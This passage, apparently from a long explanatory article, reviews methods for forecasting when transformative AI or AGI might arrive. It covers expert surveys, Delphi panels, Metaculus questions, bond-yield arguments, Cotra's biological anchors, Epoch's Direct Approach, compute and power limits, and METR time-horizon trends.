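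Earlier surveys show how much the results can depend on who is asked. Müller and Bostrom's survey had a median date of 2040, but only 29 of its 170 respondents were among the hundred most cited authors in AI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The largest group, 72 people from a conference on AGI, tended to give earlier dates than the others. In 2018 Gruetzemacher and two colleagues approached random attendees at several conferences for a survey also called *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Attendees at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at two general AI conferences, and were more certain of them.

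Building AI systems gives researchers detailed knowledge of current methods but little practice in estimating probabilities decades ahead, so even a perfectly representative survey of them would not be a survey of good forecasters. AI Impacts recommends treating its own survey results as rough estimates.

### Panels and the Delphi method

In a survey, each person answers once without seeing what the others think. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and the arguments behind them, and can then revise their own. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much. Because nobody knows who said what, a junior researcher can disagree with a famous one, and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

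IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. By the end, they still disagreed about which risks were most worrying, and only 27% put the most commonly chosen risk in their top three. Their disagreement is a good sign, because a common worry about Delphi is that people move toward the group's answer just because it is the group's. The study doesn't give a date for AGI.

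The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every few weeks or months, so researchers can follow how their views change and check the short-term forecasts. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster gave 2047 for AGI and the median expert gave 2050. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100 and use the panel's demanding definition.

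The panel's forecasts suggest that the experts expected progress to slow. In April 2026 the best AI model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight-hour tasks in the autumn of 2027, but the experts' median forecast for that was 2030. Superforecasters gave 2028, much closer to the pace implied by their own 2026 forecast, and the public gave 2037.

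Forecasters may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on chips or money, but they may also have answered the two questions without comparing them. The superforecasters' earlier date is interesting because their record over the past 18 months shows that they have mostly been slower than the experts to expect AI progress.

The panel also has a problem with questions that nobody can settle objectively. For some of them, the Institute asks experts to predict how panelists will answer when the time comes. On average, experts expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The Institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement. The expected share of panelists can be very different from the probability.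 If everyone expects an ambiguous result that about a quarter of panelists will call "rapid", the average answer will be near 23% even though nobody expects clearly rapid progress.

The AGI date has a milder version of this problem, because it depends on a majority of panelists agreeing that AGI exists. Some panelists may be factoring in how long their colleagues will take to acknowledge it.

### Metaculus and its two AGI questions

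On Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability distribution for a question and change it at any time. The site combines the forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight. Users earn points and a reputation for accuracy, but no money.

Its two best-known questions about AGI depend on specific tests. To count as "weakly general", a single AI system must pass a text-based *Turing test*, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and score at least 90% on a test of commonsense language understanding. It must also beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT and explore all 24 rooms of the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

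The question about the first "general AI system" requires more of the system. It has to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send pictures and sound and try to expose it as a machine. It must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, answer 90% of questions correctly across a wide range of academic subjects, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt.

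On Metaculus in late July 2026, the median was August 2028 for the weak version, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the stronger one, from about 1,900. Sarma and colleagues describe forecasts on such questions going from about 50 years away to about five by 2025. But during 2025 the stronger question's median moved later, from around 2031 to around 2033, before moving slightly earlier in 2026. The weak question's median has also moved later, from around 2026 or 2027 a few years ago.

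Some of this slippage is automatic, because a median forecast moves later whenever time passes without the event. The old tests also delay the question's resolution. A developer could have a system capable of meeting every condition for weak AGI but see no reason to test it on a 1984 video game, and the question would stay open until someone did.

Metaculus users expect their general AI system about 15 years before the superforecasters expect AGI, but the two targets are very different. A system that can build one model car and pass written tests, as Metaculus requires, might still be worse than a good accountant, lawyer or project manager at much of the job, whereas the superforecasters' AGI has to be better than all of them. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to be interested in this one. Nobody has asked a representative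 group of forecasters both questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from who answered.

### What interest rates imply

Investors risk their own or their clients' money, so their beliefs should show up in prices. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish use this idea to argue that interest rates would be higher if investors expected AI to enrich or kill them soon.

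Suppose you lend someone money for a year. You give up some spending now and get it back later, when you expect to be a little richer and an extra dollar will matter slightly less to you. The real interest rate that makes this just worth doing is approximately

r = ρ + γg

Here ρ is impatience (the extra return you want just for waiting), g is the growth rate of your spending, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to you as you get richer. If γ is 1, being 10% richer makes each extra dollar worth about 10% less to you.

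With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and ordinary growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. The risk of death adds a third term, δ, because you have no use for a repayment if you are dead:

r = ρ + δ + γg

If growth stayed at 2% but everyone faced a 10% chance of dying each year, the interest rate would be 13%. Interest rates therefore rise whether investors expect AI to go very well or very badly. Share prices are harder to interpret because AI could raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worth nothing.

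The rates above apply once growth or danger has arrived. A 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end can show how an uncertain future affects rates today. Suppose there is some chance that growth jumps to 30% in ten years and stays there, and that otherwise it remains at 2%. The bond's price is the average of its values in the two futures, and the yield follows from the price.

| Chance that growth jumps to 30% in ten years | Real yield on a 30-year bond today |
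|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

A 10% chance of the growth jump from AI raises the yield by less than half a percentage point. If the jump happens, lenders are hundreds of times richer after 30 years, so the repayment is worth almost nothing to them. The bond's price therefore depends almost entirely on the future without the jump. Replacing the jump with the same chance of extinction in ten years gives nearly the same yields in every row of the table except the last.

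In 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 2.5%. A yield that low makes it unlikely that investors were 90% sure of explosive growth or extinction within ten years, but it is much weaker evidence against their seeing a 10% or even a 25% chance. These yields had risen by more than two points from close to zero at the end of 2021, mostly because central banks were fighting inflation, so an extra half point from AI would be very difficult to detect.

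### Objections and a newer test

The argument also depends on AGI causing explosive growth, which many economists don't expect. A team led by the economist Ezra Karger asked 69 economists, 38 superforecasters, 52 AI experts and 401 members of the public what would happen under different speeds of AI progress. Even with rapid progress, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year, according to Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* If investors agree with the economists, then by the formula above, even certain and immediate rapid progress would raise interest rates by only about two percentage points. Low rates would then mostly show that investors don't expect explosive growth, and would be weak evidence of when AI will match human abilities.

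The gains from AI might also go to a small number of people. In the formula, g is growth in the spending of people who buy bonds, not growth in the whole economy. A worker who thinks AI will take her job has reason to save more now, which pushes rates down. Uncertainty has a similar effect, since people who can't tell whether they will be rich or poor tend to save more as a precaution.

The argument also assumes that investors who expect AGI soon can move interest rates. They could bet on higher rates by taking out long-term loans at today's rates or by short-selling long-term bonds, but either bet may lose money for years before other investors change their minds. The winnings would be useless if AI kills everyone and nearly useless if it makes everyone rich. These investors can therefore benefit only if the rest of the market comes to agree with them before AGI arrives, which weakens their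 reason to bet.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi avoid some of these problems in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by looking at how US bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024, instead of at the level of yields. If a release made investors expect transformative AI sooner, long-term yields should have risen. Instead they typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simplest version of the theory, this would mean that investors had lowered their expectations of growth or had come to think that extinction and extreme abundance were less likely.

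The result is evidence against the idea that each new model convinced bond investors that AGI was near. But there were only about 15 releases, and a lot of other news moves bond yields over several weeks. A release also changes prices only if it is better or worse than investors expected. Yields could fall after an impressive model if investors had expected an even better one, so the direction of the change doesn't show how likely they thought transformative AI was before the release.

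### Investment as an implicit forecast

Unlike most bond investors, companies that build data centers are thinking about AI when they invest. Sarma and colleagues say this investment reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". These companies can see their own unreleased models and their customers' orders, and they lose money if they are wrong.

Companies that invest heavily in AI are betting on revenue, and they can earn a lot without AGI. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips and buildings that last five years and wants a 10% annual return. It needs about $26 billion a year in extra income after running costs. It might earn that from better coding assistants and search tools, or by renting the chips to other companies. The investment is a sign that managers expect demand to grow within five years, but it would make sense whether they expected AGI in 2028 or never.

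Rivalry makes it even harder to work out what the managers believe. Suppose a company's existing business is worth $1 trillion and would lose half its value if a competitor built AGI first. If the managers think there is a 10% chance of that, the expected loss is $50 billion, and they could reasonably spend up to that much to prevent it, even if the spending never earns anything directly. Managers who thought the chance was 50% would be willing to spend $250 billion, but a shortage of chips or electricity might limit them to the same $50 billion. An outsider couldn't then tell from the two budgets which managers thought the chance was higher.

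Each company's spending also gives the others a reason to spend more. If one company doubles its budget because its managers have become more optimistic about AI, its competitors may raise theirs to avoid falling behind, even if their own views about AI haven't changed.

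## How much computing power would it take?

Some forecasters ask when spending on AI will buy enough computing power to train a transformative system. They assume that computing power is what developers lack most. The history of deep learning gives this assumption some support. Epoch AI notes that many successful deep learning algorithms were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough computing power to run them.

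### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy released probably the most influential model of this kind, *Draft report on AI timelines*, and warned that many of its numbers were still changing. She asked when a developer could afford to train a single AI model whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. Nobody knows how much computation that requires, so she used the computation that went into producing a human brain as a guide, or *biological anchor*. That computation can be counted in more than one way, so she used several anchors.

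Most of these estimates depend on how fast the brain computes. Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy thought a computer performing 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible.

The *lifetime anchor* counts the computation a person's brain does while growing up. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years, or about a billion seconds. That is only about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Cotra's median for this anchor is ten thousand times higher, at about 10^28 FLOP, because things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The lower figure would also have given a system like AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft II* player, a substantial chance of being transformative.

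The *evolution anchor* is the total computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as fast as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any one time. The total is about 10^41 FLOP.

For the three *neural network anchors*, she asked what it would cost to train an artificial network as powerful as the brain:

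training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

A *subjective second* is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second, such as three or four words of text. Scaling laws give the number of examples a model needs for training. The length of each example is the *effective horizon length*, roughly how much data the model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that guesses the next word gets feedback at once, but feedback on a business plan might take months.

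Suppose a model uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and needs 10^13 examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10^29 FLOP. If each lasts a million seconds, or about 12 days, it takes 10^35. Cotra considered the length of each example, called the horizon, the largest source of uncertainty in her forecasting model. She had no way to measure the right horizon, so she used a short range (one second to 17 minutes), a medium one (up to 12 days) and a long one (up to 32 years).

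The *genome anchor* assumes a model that computes as fast as the brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which is under a billion. It treats training as a faster version of evolution.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 30% |
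| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 60% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| All of the anchors are too low | – | 10% | 100% |

The running total of the anchors' weights gives a rough forecast. The anchors a developer can afford carry 30% of the weight at 10^33 FLOP and 60% at 3 × 10^34 FLOP, so the total passes 50% within the medium-horizon anchor. Cotra's full calculation spreads each anchor over many possible values. Together, these range from 10^24 FLOP at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10^52 FLOP at the high end of the evolution anchor.

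### When a developer could afford it

These requirements are all based on the algorithms of 2020. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. She also expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years until it was a million times lower. After 2025, she expected the budget for the largest training run to double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

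Between 2025 and 2040, these trends would make computation 64 times cheaper, budgets about 180 times larger and algorithms 32 to 180 times more efficient. Together, they would multiply *effective compute* (training compute times the gain from better algorithms since a base year) by about 370,000 to 2 million.

Cotra estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Karnofsky drew a slightly later estimate from her work, about a 50% chance by 2055. When Epoch AI asked its staff how much they trusted five timeline models, they gave Cotra's half of the total weight.

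Cotra thought the model's near-term probabilities were too high, because a developer with enough computation might still lack data or fail to satisfy regulators. She thought its long-term probabilities were too low, because researchers would have decades to find another way to build advanced AI.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reason was that she no longer thought the system would have to do nearly all the work of a remote scientist. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon build the rest. Coding also gives quick feedback, which made the short horizon more plausible. Some readers found it odd that her yearly probability fell from almost 4% in the late 2030s to 1% in the 2040s. She replied that spending couldn't keep rising so fast once companies were paying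 tens of billions of dollars to train models.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argued that forecasters can't use facts about the brain to predict when AGI will arrive. The essay is an imaginary dialogue that begins in 1988, with the roboticist Hans Moravec forecasting strong AI for around 2010. Yudkowsky's central objection is that a machine with a different design uses computation differently, so the amount the brain uses is a poor guide to how much the machine would need. The first AGI might also include parts that aren't neural networks, in which case Cotra's parameters wouldn't describe it.

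Yudkowsky also cited a half-serious rule from the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's forecast of 2050 fit the rule exactly. He suspected that her model, with so many adjustable numbers, had produced a date that forecasters feel comfortable with.

Karnofsky replied that he valued the model for bounding the date rather than pinpointing it. By the time a developer can afford to train transformative AI by brute force, someone will probably have done so or found a cheaper way. The forecasting model's date is therefore a soft upper limit, and a new kind of AI would mean an earlier arrival. He also thought Moravec's forecast looked good compared with the usual view in 1988, that such AI was nowhere close.

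The upper limit only applies if brute force works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and expected the exact GPT design to level off not far beyond GPT-3. Later models have gone much further, which favors Karnofsky, although their developers also changed how they train them. But an upper limit is less useful than a forecast. Someone who accepted the limit in 2020 would have learned that AI was likely to arrive by mid-century, but not whether 2030 was plausible. Cotra read her own result as a rough central estimate, because she thought the reasons to expect an earlier date roughly offset the reasons to expect a later one.

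### What Cotra got wrong

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast six years on in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He used a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had compared the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected with Epoch's measurements. They had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. (The rates Cotra assumed for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5, because she expected the fastest growth to come before then.)

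Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and prices. But they didn't allow for longer training runs, and they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, while the measured figure was 200%. Their underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the total error on a logarithmic scale.

Errors in a growth rate matter a lot when the gap to close is large. In 2020 the middle of Cotra's range was about 12 *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten) above GPT-3. Closing that gap takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold, so the correction alone moves the crossing from 2042 to 2032.

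Cotra said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on the image recognition study that Davidson also used, which implied a halving time of 16 months. A colleague's reading of Grace's earlier work on six other areas of computing suggested 13 to 36 months. Cotra chose a longer halving time of two to three years, reasoning that researchers can't directly optimize a transformative model before anyone has built one. Alexander says later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Researchers had already found the easy improvements on an old image test, but frontier models still had a lot of room to improve.

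In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months.

| Estimate | Halving time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 24 to 36 months | 1.3 to 1.4-fold |
| Six areas of computing | 13 to 36 months | 1.3 to 1.9-fold |
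| Image recognition | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Language models | 8 months (5 to 14) | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Epoch's figure in Crox's report card | about 7.6 months | 3-fold |

Even for language models, effective compute could be growing anywhere from 9-fold to 26-fold a year if physical computation grows fivefold a year.

In *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a critic on LessWrong argues that Alexander was too kind. The critic says that averaging several estimates cancels out random errors but doesn't help if the estimates have no connection to reality, and thinks everyone should have taken the evolution anchor's calculation about worms as a warning. That anchor has little effect on the forecast, though, because it contributes almost nothing before 2050. Dropping it and rescaling the other weights only raises the estimated chance of advanced AI by 2050 from 47% to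 about 52%.

The critic also points out that developers now improve results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers (*test-time compute*). GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A forecast based only on training compute misses this source of progress. One commenter replied that the gain is limited because very long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

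Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had also noticed before the retrospectives that Cotra's model was too confident because it used single values instead of ranges for the price and algorithm trends. The published version gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now consider likely. One forecaster who replaced her inputs with his own got a median of around 2030 from the same spreadsheet.

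### The Direct Approach

In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch estimated training computation without relying on comparisons with the brain. They asked how well a model would have to predict human writing before people could no longer tell its text from a person's, then used a scaling law to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a model. A model that could write new scientific papers as convincingly as scientists do could presumably take over much of their intellectual work.

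The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on a language model called Chinchilla:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the *loss*, the model's average error in predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is constant because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as developers add parameters and data. Their sum, the *reducible loss* R, measures how far the model is from writing like a person.

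Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely a person and the model each are to write any given sentence. With each token of human text, the natural logarithm of the judge's odds that a person wrote it rises by R on average. To go from even odds to 90% confidence, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, and the logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. So

tokens needed to tell = 2.2/R

If R, the model's reducible loss per token, is 0.01, the judge needs about 220 tokens to tell the model's text from a human's. For the model to pass as human over 10,000 tokens, about the length of a scientific paper, R has to be as low as 0.00022. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP). Reaching this R would take at least about 4 × 10^43 FLOP, more than Cotra's median estimate for all of evolution.

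Real judges are much worse than the ideal one. If people need 50 times as much text to reach the same confidence, R can be 50 times higher and the model will still pass. The same formula then gives very different requirements:

| Text a human judge needs, compared with the ideal judge | R | Training requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount | 0.00022 | 4 × 10^43 FLOP |
| 10 times as much | 0.0022 | 10^37 FLOP |
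| 50 times as much | 0.011 | 3 × 10^32 FLOP |
| 100 times as much | 0.022 | 3 × 10^30 FLOP |

A tenfold change in the judge's skill changes the estimated computing requirement by a factor of about three million. The estimate also depends on the constants in the scaling law. In 2024 Besiroglu and three colleagues refitted DeepMind's data and found different values, which lower the third requirement in the table to about 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

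Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound because imitation is a wasteful way to build a capable system. To pass as human, a model has to reproduce people's stylistic habits and even their mistakes, but it doesn't need these to do science. A developer could reach the same ability with less computation by training the model on the work itself.

The upper bound assumes that the scaling law still holds for training runs many orders of magnitude larger than the ones DeepMind fitted it to. It also assumes that a model that can write convincingly about a task can do the task. But a model might write a convincing paper about an experiment without being able to plan the experiment or notice that it had gone wrong. If either assumption fails, the true requirement could be higher than the bound.

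### Working out a crossing date

Once a forecaster has a requirement, whether from a brain or a scaling law, she can work out the date with one formula:

years = ln(requirement/current compute) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

The largest training run that outsiders had estimated by mid-2025 used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If physical computation grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times more efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Starting from that run in mid-2025, effective compute would reach a requirement of 10^32 FLOP in ln(200,000)/ln(15), or 12.2/2.71, which is 4.5 years, at the start of 2030. It would reach 10^36 FLOP in 7.9 years, in the middle of 2033.

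| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to 10^32 FLOP | Years to 10^36 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 15-fold | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| 10.7-fold (Epoch's measurement) | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| 3.6-fold (the earlier expectation) | 9.5 | 16.7 |
| 15-fold for four years, then 4-fold | 5.0 | 11.6 |

With 15-fold annual growth, making the requirement 10,000 times larger adds only 3.4 years. When growth is this fast, the forecast depends less on which anchor is right and more on whether the growth lasts. The last row shows what could happen if training budgets stop growing in 2029 and further growth comes only from better algorithms and cheaper chips. The date for the lower requirement hardly changes, because that requirement is nearly met by then, but the date for the higher one moves from 2033 to early 2037.

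The requirement and the starting point also have to use the same base year. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in Cotra's 2020 terms. That is already above the median of her lifetime anchor, yet no transformative model has appeared. If the requirement of 10^36 FLOP is also in 2020 terms, training runs reach it in 5.9 years, two years sooner than in the table.

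### Power, chips and data

Physical computation can't grow fivefold a year for long. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training and draws around 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP that lasts 100 days needs about 145,000 of these chips and 200 megawatts of power.

If computing power grew fivefold each year for 4.5 years, the largest run would be 1,400 times bigger. On the same chips, it would draw 280 gigawatts, more than half the average electricity consumption of the United States. If chips became four or five times more efficient and the run were extended to 300 days, it would still need around 20 gigawatts, about as much as 20 large nuclear reactors produce.

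In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with power and chip manufacturing as the tightest constraints. Reaching that size from the 2025 starting point would require physical computation to grow about threefold a year. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, effective compute would reach 10^32 FLOP in 5.6 years, compared with 4.5 at the original rate. Reaching 10^36 at the original rate would take a run of more than 10^32 physical operations, hundreds of times larger than what they considered feasible by 2030.

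Training data could also run short. The Chinchilla results suggest training on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need around 800 trillion tokens, but Epoch has estimated the supply of usable public text at about 300 trillion. Developers can reuse text, add images and video, or have models generate practice problems, but nobody knows how well these substitutes would work at that scale.

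Money is another limit. Crox expected the trend in spending to last until about 2030. After that, each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars to build data centers for its next generation of models, and he doubted that investors would pay unless AGI looked very close.

### When AI speeds up its own development

In Cotra's model, the trends continue at the same pace regardless of what AI can do. In Davidson's model, from *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), AI can instead do a growing share of human tasks as effective compute rises, including some of the research that improves chips and algorithms. AI's usefulness also attracts more investment in this model.

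His central estimates were that AI would need 100 times more effective compute to go from automating 1% of tasks to 20%, and 10,000 times more than that to reach 100%. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, the second step would take 3.4 years without any help from AI.

AI could shorten the second step by speeding up research. In a simplified calculation, if AI does a fraction f of research work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is 1.25 times as fast when AI does 20% of the work, twice as fast at 50% and ten times as fast at 90%. If research on algorithms went twice as fast, their efficiency would improve ninefold a year instead of threefold. Effective compute would then grow 45-fold a year, and the second step would take 2.4 years. The real gain would probably be smaller, because experiments need chips as well as ideas,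 and each improvement tends to take more research than the last.

Davidson himself estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by their economic value, to AI that can do all of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. Alexander says that adding this feedback to Cotra's model moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The feedback affects the last few years most, because AI has to be fairly capable before it can help much.

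Crox updated the model in 2025 and got a date of around 2030. He used Epoch's new growth figures and also lowered the computing requirement, though Astral Codex Ten attributes the earlier date to the growth figures. The version he used originally put full automation in about 2040, and the new growth figures alone moved it to late 2034. He lowered the requirement from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32 by assuming that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then applying Davidson's estimates of the gap between that level and full automation. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028, before he allowed for slower growth in spending. Much of the update therefore depends on the 2.5% figure, which Crox admitted was hard to support with data.

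The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), which Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues at Epoch released in 2025, models a similar feedback across the whole economy. Davidson and Cotra projected spending on AI, but in GATE investors decide each year how much to spend on chips and on hardware and software research, based on the returns they expect. More effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Building very quickly costs more, which slows the process. The user still has to choose how much effective compute full automation needs, so GATE is better suited to comparing scenarios than to predicting when advanced AI will arrive.

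Sarma and colleagues found that the central estimates of compute-based models now fall in the 2030s. They want independent researchers to test these models as thoroughly as climate models, since governments and investors increasingly rely on them. Forecasters have also begun to replace the most speculative input, the estimate of required compute based on the human brain. The AI Futures Project instead uses measured time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an automated coder.

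## What does measured progress in AI systems imply?

Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for their results to be useful in comparing them. A forecaster who wants a longer trend therefore has to compare models that took different tests. METR's time horizons make this possible because METR rates every task by how long it takes a skilled person.

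### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take people a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

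Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR set each task's length at the average time of the people who succeeded (a geometric mean), or made its own estimate for the 21 tasks without timings. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fitted a curve for each model:

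chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into 50%. METR fits h and β to the model's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's *50% time horizon*. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one.

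The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works on them, which may be a few minutes. The model still fails many tasks shorter than its horizon.

In 2025 the horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether success rates fall with task length the way a radioactive substance decays over time. If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured gaps are wider, partly because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly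 in difficulty for AI.

### The doubling time and its revisions

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date and got a nearly straight line, with the horizon doubling every 207 days, or about seven months (95% interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

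The researchers trust the slope of the trend line more than any single model's horizon. If the hour-long tasks in their collection happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the doubling time hardly changes.

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, which added long tasks and removed some flawed ones. It recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. The estimated trend depended heavily on which years METR included. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

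METR revised the chart again in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is the same tenfold growth a year.

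### Extending the line

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster works out how many doublings remain:

months = doubling time × log₂(target horizon/current horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 14 times as long, so reaching it requires 3.8 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the trend reaches a month of work 15 months later, in May 2027. For 80% success, the starting point is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of about three hours in April 2026.

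| Success rate and starting point | Doubling time | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, from 12 hours | 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 50%, from 12 hours | 7 months | April 2028 | May 2030 |
| 80%, from 3 hours | 4 months | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| 80%, from 3 hours | 7 months | August 2029 | September 2031 |

Requiring AI systems to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% makes every projected date about 10 months later if the length of tasks they can complete doubles every four months, and about 16 months later if it doubles every seven. The doubling rate matters more for longer tasks. At 50% success, the slower rate delays the projected date by 11 months for tasks that take a person a month of work, and by 22 months for tasks that take a year.

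Starting from Claude Opus 4.6, the faster line gives a horizon of 40 hours for September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, and the slower line gives 24 hours. A horizon of about a work week therefore fits the faster line, though it's a single result.

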